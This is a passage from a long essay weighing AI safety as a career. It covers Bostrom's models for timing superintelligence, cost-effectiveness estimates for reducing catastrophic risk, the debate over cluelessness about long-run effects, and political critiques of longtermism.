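| 50% | none | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 21 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

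These falls are proportional, so a 10% fall takes a 50% risk to 45%. When safety progress is very slow, waiting often reduces the risk too little to make up for the deaths in the meantime. When it is very fast, most of the risk is soon gone, so waiting longer adds little. Long delays make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate pace or slower.

The best delay also depends on other assumptions. For a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay is 9.4 years. If people discount later years of life by 3% a year, it rises to 11.3 years. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay drops to 6.7 years, because every year of waiting postpones the better life. If that life is ten times as good, the best delay is 4.1 years, and no improvement would take it below about 3.6. People may also value the thousandth year of life less than the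 fiftieth, which makes the gamble less attractive and the best delay longer.

Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then test the system itself. In his more elaborate models, the best policy is therefore often to pause for months or a few years at that point, and in some cases to reach it faster. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

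At a 10% risk, a year's delay gives the average person one more certain year of ordinary life, but also a 1 in 40 chance of dying before the launch and losing a 90% chance of 1,400 more years. The net loss is 30.5 expected years. Cutting the risk by one percentage point gains 14 expected years, so it justifies a delay of about five and a half months, compared with 10 million years in the 2003 paper.

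That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence would give people only 60 years instead of 40, each person would lose about 0.35 expected years of life from a year's delay and gain 0.6 from a one-percentage-point gain in safety, so that gain would justify a delay of about 20 months. If superintelligence wouldn't lengthen or improve lives, existing people would lose nothing by waiting. The case for hurrying therefore depends on what AI would do for medicine, and someone who doubts that AI will end ageing soon has little reason to accept it.

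The best launch date also differs between people. At the same 10% risk, someone with ten years left should accept a delay of only about six weeks to cut the risk by one percentage point, while someone with 60 years left should accept more than eight months. Bostrom points out that the old and the sick have the most to gain from an early launch, and that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would favor an earlier date.

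None of this is Bostrom's final view. He left the analysis that counts future generations for later work, which may never get done, according to a preface to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the discussion below that version, he wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered, but he thought it might be one part of a more plausible mixed view. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also warns that a badly run pause could push development into military or secret programmes, or turn into a permanent ban, and says that its models don't on their own support any particular policy.

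### The critics' case

These disclaimers did not satisfy the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the biggest influences on his thinking about AI. In *Full speed ahead!*, he accused Bostrom of leaving himself an easy way out, since Bostrom can answer any objection to the reckless conclusion by saying that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for which calculation they publish first, especially when the other one may come too late.

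His more substantial complaint is that the model measures people's wellbeing and mostly ignores what they want. He doubts that the average person would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for living to 1,000. Many people also care about what happens after their deaths. The paper also never mentions consent, and Häggström thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

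Bostrom has answered similar points from other readers. He agreed that people care about more than their own years of life, and noted that the paper discusses concern for relatives. Wanting one's children to have long lives favours waiting, but wanting one's parents to survive favours speed. He compared the question of who should decide to surgery, where the patient makes the final choice but can still use an analysis of the odds. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't supply the missing consent, since other patients' agreement doesn't usually allow surgeons to operate on someone who refuses.

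One forum critic asked what politicians would say if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death. They would surely call it a catastrophe, yet under the model nothing would be lost. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their current citizens than to serving all possible future people, and that his earlier papers had also followed a single moral view to its conclusions. Both replies seem right, but the critic's point still stands, because caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any.

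The same critic said that, by this reasoning, earlier generations should have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. This is partly true of the model, under which people with 40 years left should accept any gamble with more than about a 3% chance of giving them 1,400 more years, even if failure kills everyone.

Another critic pointed to a footnote in which Bostrom says that the probability of doom can stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The first model then treats a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as a plan that certainly kills 97% of people and gives the other 3% very long lives. Most people would find that plan monstrous. The all-or-nothing gamble looks worse still to anyone who cares even slightly about future generations, because the plan leaves survivors who could have descendants.

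Bostrom answered that 97% is the point where life expectancy stops rising and was never meant as an acceptable risk. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to progress, and that the plan would leave people with very unequal lives. The critic replied that the later models have the same problem. With a 50% risk that falls by 5% a year, they put the best launch date at a time when the risk is still 32%. This is the most damaging objection, because the recommended delays look too short even to people who only modestly want humanity to continue and don't believe in trillions of future lives.

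### What a safer decade is worth to people alive now

The value of preventing a catastrophe doesn't depend on Bostrom's 1,400 years either. In *The person affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis (2018) made a deliberately cautious estimate using ordinary lifespans. With 7.6 billion people who have an average of 32.5 years left, extinction tomorrow would mean the loss of 247 billion years of life. He assumed a 1% risk of extinction, spread evenly over the century, and that spending $1 billion a year would cut it to 0.99%. The average cost was about $9,200 per year of life saved, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. Lewis called that a good buy, better than extra healthcare spending in rich countries, but probably not the best one. The average is about 90 times Thorstad's benchmark of $100 for the best global health charities.

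The estimate depends heavily on the size of the risk and when it comes. If the chance of extinction were 10% over the next twenty years, the annual risk would be fifty times what Lewis assumed, and the same proportional cut would cost about $180 per year of life. A danger late in the century is worth much less effort on this view, since most of the people it would kill aren't alive yet. So a person-affecting reader has to care when advanced AI will arrive, in a way that a total utilitarian doesn't.

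Estimates of how much money can achieve vary even more. The forum essay *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* puts the cost of saving a present life by reducing AI risk at $375, compared with $4,500 for charities that distribute bednets. Lewis's average is about $300,000 per life, 800 times as much. Part of the gap arises because the essay assumes a risk ten times higher, and most of the rest because it assumes that a 1% proportional cut in that risk would cost $3 billion instead of $100 billion. Neither spending figure is based on data. The essay concludes only that the two causes are roughly comparable if future people don't count. One commenter guessed that donations now achieve 10 to 100 times less per dollar than the first billion dollars did, which would make AI work anywhere from slightly better to much worse than bednets.

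Governments already spend far more than $4,500 to save a life, so government spending on preventing catastrophes is easier to justify. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use Toby Ord's estimates to calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. They propose precautions costing less than $400 billion over the decade, which they expect to lower the risk of a catastrophe killing at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points.

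That would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Valuing each life at $7 million, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, and discounting steeply for the ten-year wait gives a benefit of $646 billion. About $517 billion goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 points is more likely, which would make the benefits more than five times the costs.

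They regard this as a better argument to put to governments than astronomical waste, which would justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for tiny reductions in risk. No democracy could sustain such a policy. One weakness in their own argument is the estimated 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk, which they defend by saying that the precautions would surely prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 worlds like ours. Most of the money would also go to precautions against pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI. But on their figures, that $10 billion pays for itself if it lowers the risk by about one chance in 65,000.

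Passing this test doesn't make AI safety the best career. On the cautious assumption, the whole package saves five million people worldwide for $400 billion, or $80,000 each, which is cheap by US government standards but expensive compared with bednets. For someone who counts only existing people, the choice of career therefore depends on how likely a disaster is within the lifetimes of people now alive, and how much one more worker could reduce that risk. If the risk over the next two decades is 10% and the work is tractable, AI safety can still be among the best options, or the best, particularly for someone with an unusual talent for it. If the risk is 1% over a century, global health will usually be the better choice.

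Counting only existing people also changes the choice of work within the field. For the present generation, extinction is only slightly worse than a disaster that kills 99% of people, a point that *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?* draws from Parfit's comparison. Refuges that would let a few survivors rebuild therefore lose most of their appeal, while preventing pandemics becomes more appealing.

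Someone who counts only existing people disagrees with the total utilitarian most sharply about pauses. If they expect superintelligence to bring 1,400-year lives, they should value a percentage point of safety 35 times as highly as if they expected it to change nothing, because each survivor would gain 1,400 years instead of 40. The same belief makes each year of delay very harmful. It supports technical research, testing and a short pause before deployment, but not a campaign to halt AI for decades unless the risk is very high and falling slowly.

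## Can anyone act well on guesses about the far future?

People who care about future generations still need to know which actions will help them. In *Cluelessness* (2016), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished a harmless version of this problem from a serious one.

If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you delay her and everyone you both meet by a few seconds, which changes when some couples conceive and so which children are born. What those children do will matter far more than one safe crossing. These effects don't fade with time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out, because when many independent effects are randomly good or bad, the expected size of their total grows with the square root of their number. So nobody can tell whether helping her will turn out for the best.

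Greaves thinks we can still decide what to do despite this simple cluelessness. For any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so they cancel out in the expected value, and the decision depends only on the benefit to the old lady.

Complex cluelessness arises when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. Charity evaluators count the children saved, but saving children also affects the population. It may grow because more children survive, or shrink because parents then choose to have fewer. A larger population could strain the environment or produce more inventions. Such effects may well outweigh the lives saved, and the arguments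 about them don't come in matching pairs the way the dictator stories do.

In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019), Andreas Mogensen drew a more radical conclusion. He supposed that such poor evidence doesn't justify a single precise probability, and represented a person's beliefs by a set of probability functions. Under his maximality rule, you should prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value on every function in the set. He compared bednets, which save a child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a critically ill child a wish. On Bostrom's figures, even a tiny effect on extinction risk would outweigh the difference between them. If one reasonable probability function favours Make-A-Wish, an impartial donor need not prefer bednets.

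The donor doesn't have to think the charities are equally good either. If they were exactly equal, an extra dollar's worth of good from one would make it the better choice, but it wouldn't if they were incomparable.

Mogensen doubted that work aimed directly at the far future, including warnings about AI, would fare better, because nobody can observe whether it achieves its ultimate aim. He admitted that he couldn't prove anyone's probabilities must be so spread out. He was also still inclined to believe in the usual effective altruist priorities, but he knew of no decision theory that supported them without playing down the uncertainty.

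80,000 Hours replies that we are least clueless about preventing extinction. The later effects of a bednet could be good or bad overall, whereas extinction would end every later chance to do good or correct mistakes. This answers the bednet example well, but it assumes that the future would be good on balance and that work to prevent extinction lowers the risk. Anthony DiGiovanni, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, has challenged both assumptions.

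### The argument from unawareness

DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, a summary of a series of posts from the year before, breaks his argument into three premises.

- **Normative:** To justify preferring action A to action B on impartial grounds, you must in some sense expect that an idealised version of yourself, able to add up all the consequences of both, would give A the higher expected value. It isn't enough that A seems sensible.
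- **Conceptual:** If your understanding of the consequences is coarse enough, you have no argument for expecting that value to be higher, lower or equal. You shouldn't invent a precise number or force yourself to make a best guess.
- **Empirical:** Our understanding of any two actions is that coarse, partly because we have never thought of many of their possible consequences.

If all three are true, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer any action to any other.

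DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, applied this to research on AI control. He sorted the long-run future into four outcomes: rogue AIs settle space, relatively benevolent humans do, relatively malevolent humans do, or something else happens, including everything nobody has thought of. To find the net effect of the research, he multiplied each outcome's value by the change in that outcome's probability and added the results.

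Suppose the research lowers the chance of the rogue AI outcome by 2 percentage points. Benevolent humans gain 1 point of that, malevolent humans 0.1 and other futures 0.9. Let the rogue AI future be worth 0.7 on some scale, the malevolent one −0.2 and the others 0. If the benevolent future is worth 2, the net effect is

(−0.02 × 0.7) + (0.01 × 2) + (0.001 × −0.2) + (0.009 × 0) = +0.0058.

But humans might cooperate less than AIs, or reflect less before permanently fixing their values. If the benevolent future is worth only 0.2, the same calculation gives −0.0122, meaning that research that prevents AI takeovers makes the future worse. DiGiovanni produced similar reversals by changing other assumptions.

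| What changes between the two estimates | Better case | Worse case |
|---|---|---|
| The benevolent future is worth 2, or 0.2 | +0.0058 | −0.0122 |
| The research lowers the chance of rogue AI by 0.5 points, or raises it by 0.5 | +0.0005 | −0.0045 |
| The 0.2 points taken from rogue AI all go to benevolent humans, or mostly to other, bad futures | +0.0010 | −0.0003 |

The research might raise the chance of a takeover by making AI companies complacent. It might also prevent a takeover but contribute to a race that ends in a war with new weapons.

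DiGiovanni says he made these numbers up. He argues that nobody has grounds for much narrower ranges, and that averaging the estimates would bring back the arbitrary precision he wants to avoid. Like Mogensen, he would call the research better than doing nothing only if it were better on every reasonable estimate. Since it isn't, he suspends judgement.

The first reversal is the easiest to resist, because it depends on a future run by rogue AIs being worth a lot. If that future is worth nothing, the research has a positive effect (+0.0018) even when the benevolent future is worth only 0.2. The second is harder to dismiss, because the rogue AI future is already valued at zero in that case. But it depends on whether control research makes companies careless, and people can gather evidence on that without knowing anything about the far future.

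### Can best guesses still guide us?

Greaves herself later defended strong longtermism with Will MacAskill, in a paper that Elliott Thornley's *Summary* condenses. They assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. Each $100 then lowers the chance of catastrophe by one in a trillion. If we expect 10^24 future people, that saves a trillion lives in expectation, and with only 10^14 people it still saves 100. The same $100 spent on bednets saves about 0.02 lives.

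Greaves and MacAskill treat unawareness much like ordinary uncertainty, by adding a catch-all outcome for everything we haven't thought of and continuing to compare expected values. Failing to think of a possibility, like lacking a piece of information, may then lead to a worse decision but not an irrational one. They also doubt that any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which AI safety work saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100.

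DiGiovanni replies that this understates how badly such work could backfire. Greaves and MacAskill reach 0.001 by assuming a smaller future, a lower risk and less effective spending. The spending still does some good on those assumptions, whereas some of DiGiovanni's estimates are negative. He also rejects the comparison with ordinary uncertainty, where we can describe the outcomes we are weighing. A catch-all contains outcomes that nobody has described, so he argues that any precise value for it is arbitrary.

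Others argue that unknown effects should cancel out, since nobody knows whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni answers that this ignorance is not evidence that they cancel out, because each newly discovered risk or benefit should change our view of what else we have missed. Robi Rahman, a commenter, found this encouraging because if discoveries show which way our estimates are biased, we can correct them and act. DiGiovanni replied that the discoveries give reasons to correct our estimates in several directions, with no clear overall result.

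Gregory Lewis takes a middle position in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility* (2023). He agrees that just assigning numbers to everything is too glib, but he would rather deal with deep uncertainty by asking how fragile a probability is, meaning how easily more evidence or thought would change it. He also argues that forecasters do better than chance on hard geopolitical questions, which gives some support to guesses about which actions tend to be better. DiGiovanni doubts that we can tell how far this skill carries over to predicting the effects of our actions on the whole future.

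The AI researcher Richard Ngo objects that ordinary decisions involve the same kind of ignorance. People eat lunch without listing every way a sandwich could kill them. DiGiovanni answers that we understand roughly how food affects the body and have a long record of safe lunches, so filling in the missing details differently wouldn't change the decision. For the far future we have neither, and effective altruists have repeatedly found considerations that reversed their view of a project.

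Ben West questioned that history in the discussion *AMA* (Tremlett and DiGiovanni, 2026) and asked for a clear example of a reversal. DiGiovanni suggested campaigns against eating beef, which looked less attractive once advocates realised that people might switch to smaller animals and so cause many more animals to suffer. West remembered reading about that problem in a 2007 post, and thought that effective altruists now mostly discuss more precise versions of the ideas they had in 2016. DiGiovanni answered that people had known of such risks only vaguely and so gave them too little weight.

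West's memories weaken the evidence from recent history, but effective altruism is a young movement. In Greaves and MacAskill's own, older example, a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have backed spreading Christianity by force, without any idea of what science would later achieve.

In August 2026 the forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument. Aldred (2026) reported in *Results cluelessness critiques competition* that it drew 76 essays and that the judges withheld a top prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Their verdict is weak evidence that the argument is sound, because the judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni himself and Jesse Clifton, whom DiGiovanni credits with key points in the argument.

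Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, which shared second place, made the strongest criticism. He argues that under the maximality rule, one extreme estimate can turn a clear preference into complete indecision, and that the boundary between reasonable and extreme estimates is arbitrary. He would let preferences come in degrees, for example by comparing the midpoints of two ranges. One judge replied that the ranges are too fuzzy even for that comparison.

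Another entry, *Challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, keeps the whole set of estimates. It discards actions that are best on none of them, then picks an action that is uniquely best on at least one estimate. A judge thought this was too weak a reason to act. For example, staying at a relatively responsible AI company might be best on one estimate but terrible on another, on which it would be better to leave and campaign for a pause.

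Vinding seems right that the rule is the weak point. When a reader asked how to decide which estimates to include, DiGiovanni answered that nobody has a complete standard for setting probabilities. Without one, it is too easy to find an estimate on which an action does harm, and under the rule that estimate is enough to block any preference. But dropping the rule doesn't make the best guess reliable. Someone who works on AI safety because of a guess that could easily change should keep looking for evidence that the work backfires, and be ready to leave if they find it.

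### What cluelessness would mean for a career

If DiGiovanni is right, nobody has an impartial reason to prefer a career in AI safety to any other. The same is true of distributing bednets, so his argument doesn't favour global health. It also doesn't undermine reasons based on other values, such as honesty and compassion. Someone could still work on AI safety to protect their family, or because they think it is wrong to stand by while companies endanger people.

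What people should do if they reject the argument depends on which premise they reject. Someone who thinks we may ignore the consequences we are clueless about should arguably work on problems nearer in time. Someone who trusts best guesses should try to include even the strangest considerations. Another option is to save resources and learn more before acting, but DiGiovanni doubts even this, because reflection could lead your future self to attempt something worse. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* objects that learning helps with most other goals, and asks why impartial altruism should be different. In the discussion there, a reader who works on animal welfare said that without DiGiovanni's posts they would have been significantly more likely to work on AI safety.

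### Could the argument excuse harm?

DiGiovanni thinks we can't tell whether longtermist projects help, while other critics think longtermism is already doing harm. The philosopher Émile Torres, a former longtermist, argued in *Against longtermism* (2021) that if the future could hold trillions of lives, almost any harm to people now can seem justified. By that reasoning, even severe climate change is a minor concern as long as humanity survives and recovers.

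Strict utilitarians have no easy answer to this. Suppose killing 50 million people were certain to cut extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point and had no other effects. A strict utilitarian who accepted Bostrom's estimate that such a cut is worth 100 million lives would have to approve of the killing. Bostrom doesn't recommend anything like this in his papers, and in the 2013 one he accepts that there are other moral aims.

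Longtermists can reply by accepting side constraints, which are moral limits that hold even when breaking them would do more good, such as a ban on killing innocent people. Greaves and MacAskill's claim about what we ought to do covers only cases where no serious constraint applies. That answers the worry about killing but does much less to answer the worry about neglect. No constraint stops a donor from moving money from bednets to AI research, although children may die as a result. Greaves and MacAskill also think that very high stakes can override personal freedoms, as in wartime, when people may have to give up luxuries or life with their families.

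Another reply, based on moral uncertainty, is that nobody should follow utilitarianism to extremes because it may be false. This works only if we limit how far one moral theory can outweigh the others. If we simply multiply each theory's probability by what would be at stake if it were true, even a 1% credence in total utilitarianism leaves 10^14 of Bostrom's 10^16 lives.

Fears of neglect have some basis in what longtermists have written. Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis suggested that saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because of its larger effects on innovation and the economy. Complex cluelessness is a strong objection to this reasoning, which depends on the sort of indirect effects that Greaves thinks we can't weigh. Longtermism also need not go so far in practice. Greaves and Tarsney point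 out in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view, which leaves open how much society should invest in longtermist priorities.

### People as containers

Torres also objects that longtermists treat people as containers for value, so that the amount of happiness matters but not who has it. The objection applies directly to total utilitarianism, which would approve of painlessly replacing everyone alive with slightly happier people. It also applies to Bostrom's calculation, which counts people who never exist as losses in the same way as people who die.

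A utilitarian can answer that happiness matters only because people matter, so adding up their happiness is a way of caring about each of them. That explains why we should make people happy, but not why creating a new person could make up for losing an existing one.

One entry in the forum competition proposed a view meant to keep concern for future people without this implication. On this view, everyone who will exist has a claim not to suffer serious harm, but nobody has a claim to be created, and no amount of happiness for merely possible people can outweigh a claim. Preventing an AI disaster can still be a duty, because the disaster would kill and injure people. The drawback is that if everyone freely chose to have no children, the resulting extinction would wrong nobody, however much happiness it prevented.

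### Whom does longtermism serve?

The philosopher Alice Crary's objections are mainly political. Her essay *Against "Effective Altruism"* (2021), in *Radical Philosophy*, argues that effective altruists favour interventions whose results they can measure, and so undervalue movements that try to change the institutions behind poverty and other injustices. Her *The Toxic Ideology of Longtermism* (2023), in the same journal, argues that longtermists draw attention away from present injustice and from the economic system that produces many of the dangers they fear. Greaves mentions a related worry about bednets, that health services funded by outsiders may weaken people's demands on their own governments.

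The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, who used to co-lead Google's AI ethics team, wrote *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) with Torres. TESCREAL is their acronym for seven overlapping movements, from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism. They trace these movements to 20th-century eugenics and argue that the movements drive the race to build AGI, while existing AI systems exploit workers and harm marginalised groups. They want developers to build systems for well-defined tasks, because engineers can test such systems properly.

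The history doesn't show that Bostrom's argument is wrong, since people with bad motives can hold true beliefs. Part of the criticism applies to his text, because he assumes that filling space with people or digital minds would be good. But he did not argue for a race, since he told utilitarians to put safety before speed.

The charge is stronger against how people have used the argument. If Bengio is right that even safety work inside frontier AI companies isn't slowing the race enough, a longtermist who joins such a company may be helping to create the danger as well as making the company's owners richer.

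It is harder to show that longtermism takes money and talent from present problems, because we would have to know what the donors and researchers would otherwise have done. Some might have worked in global health and others in finance. Longtermists can reply that preventing an AI catastrophe would protect people alive today. That is true if the risk is large and near, but preventing a catastrophe would not help a worker whom an AI company underpays now, or someone who lost a job or a loan because of a biased system.

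Independent testing, legal liability for AI companies, and limits on their owners' power could reduce both present harms and the risk of a later disaster. Someone who agrees with Crary or Gebru but still fears an AI catastrophe has good reason to look for a career in one of these areas before applying to a frontier company.
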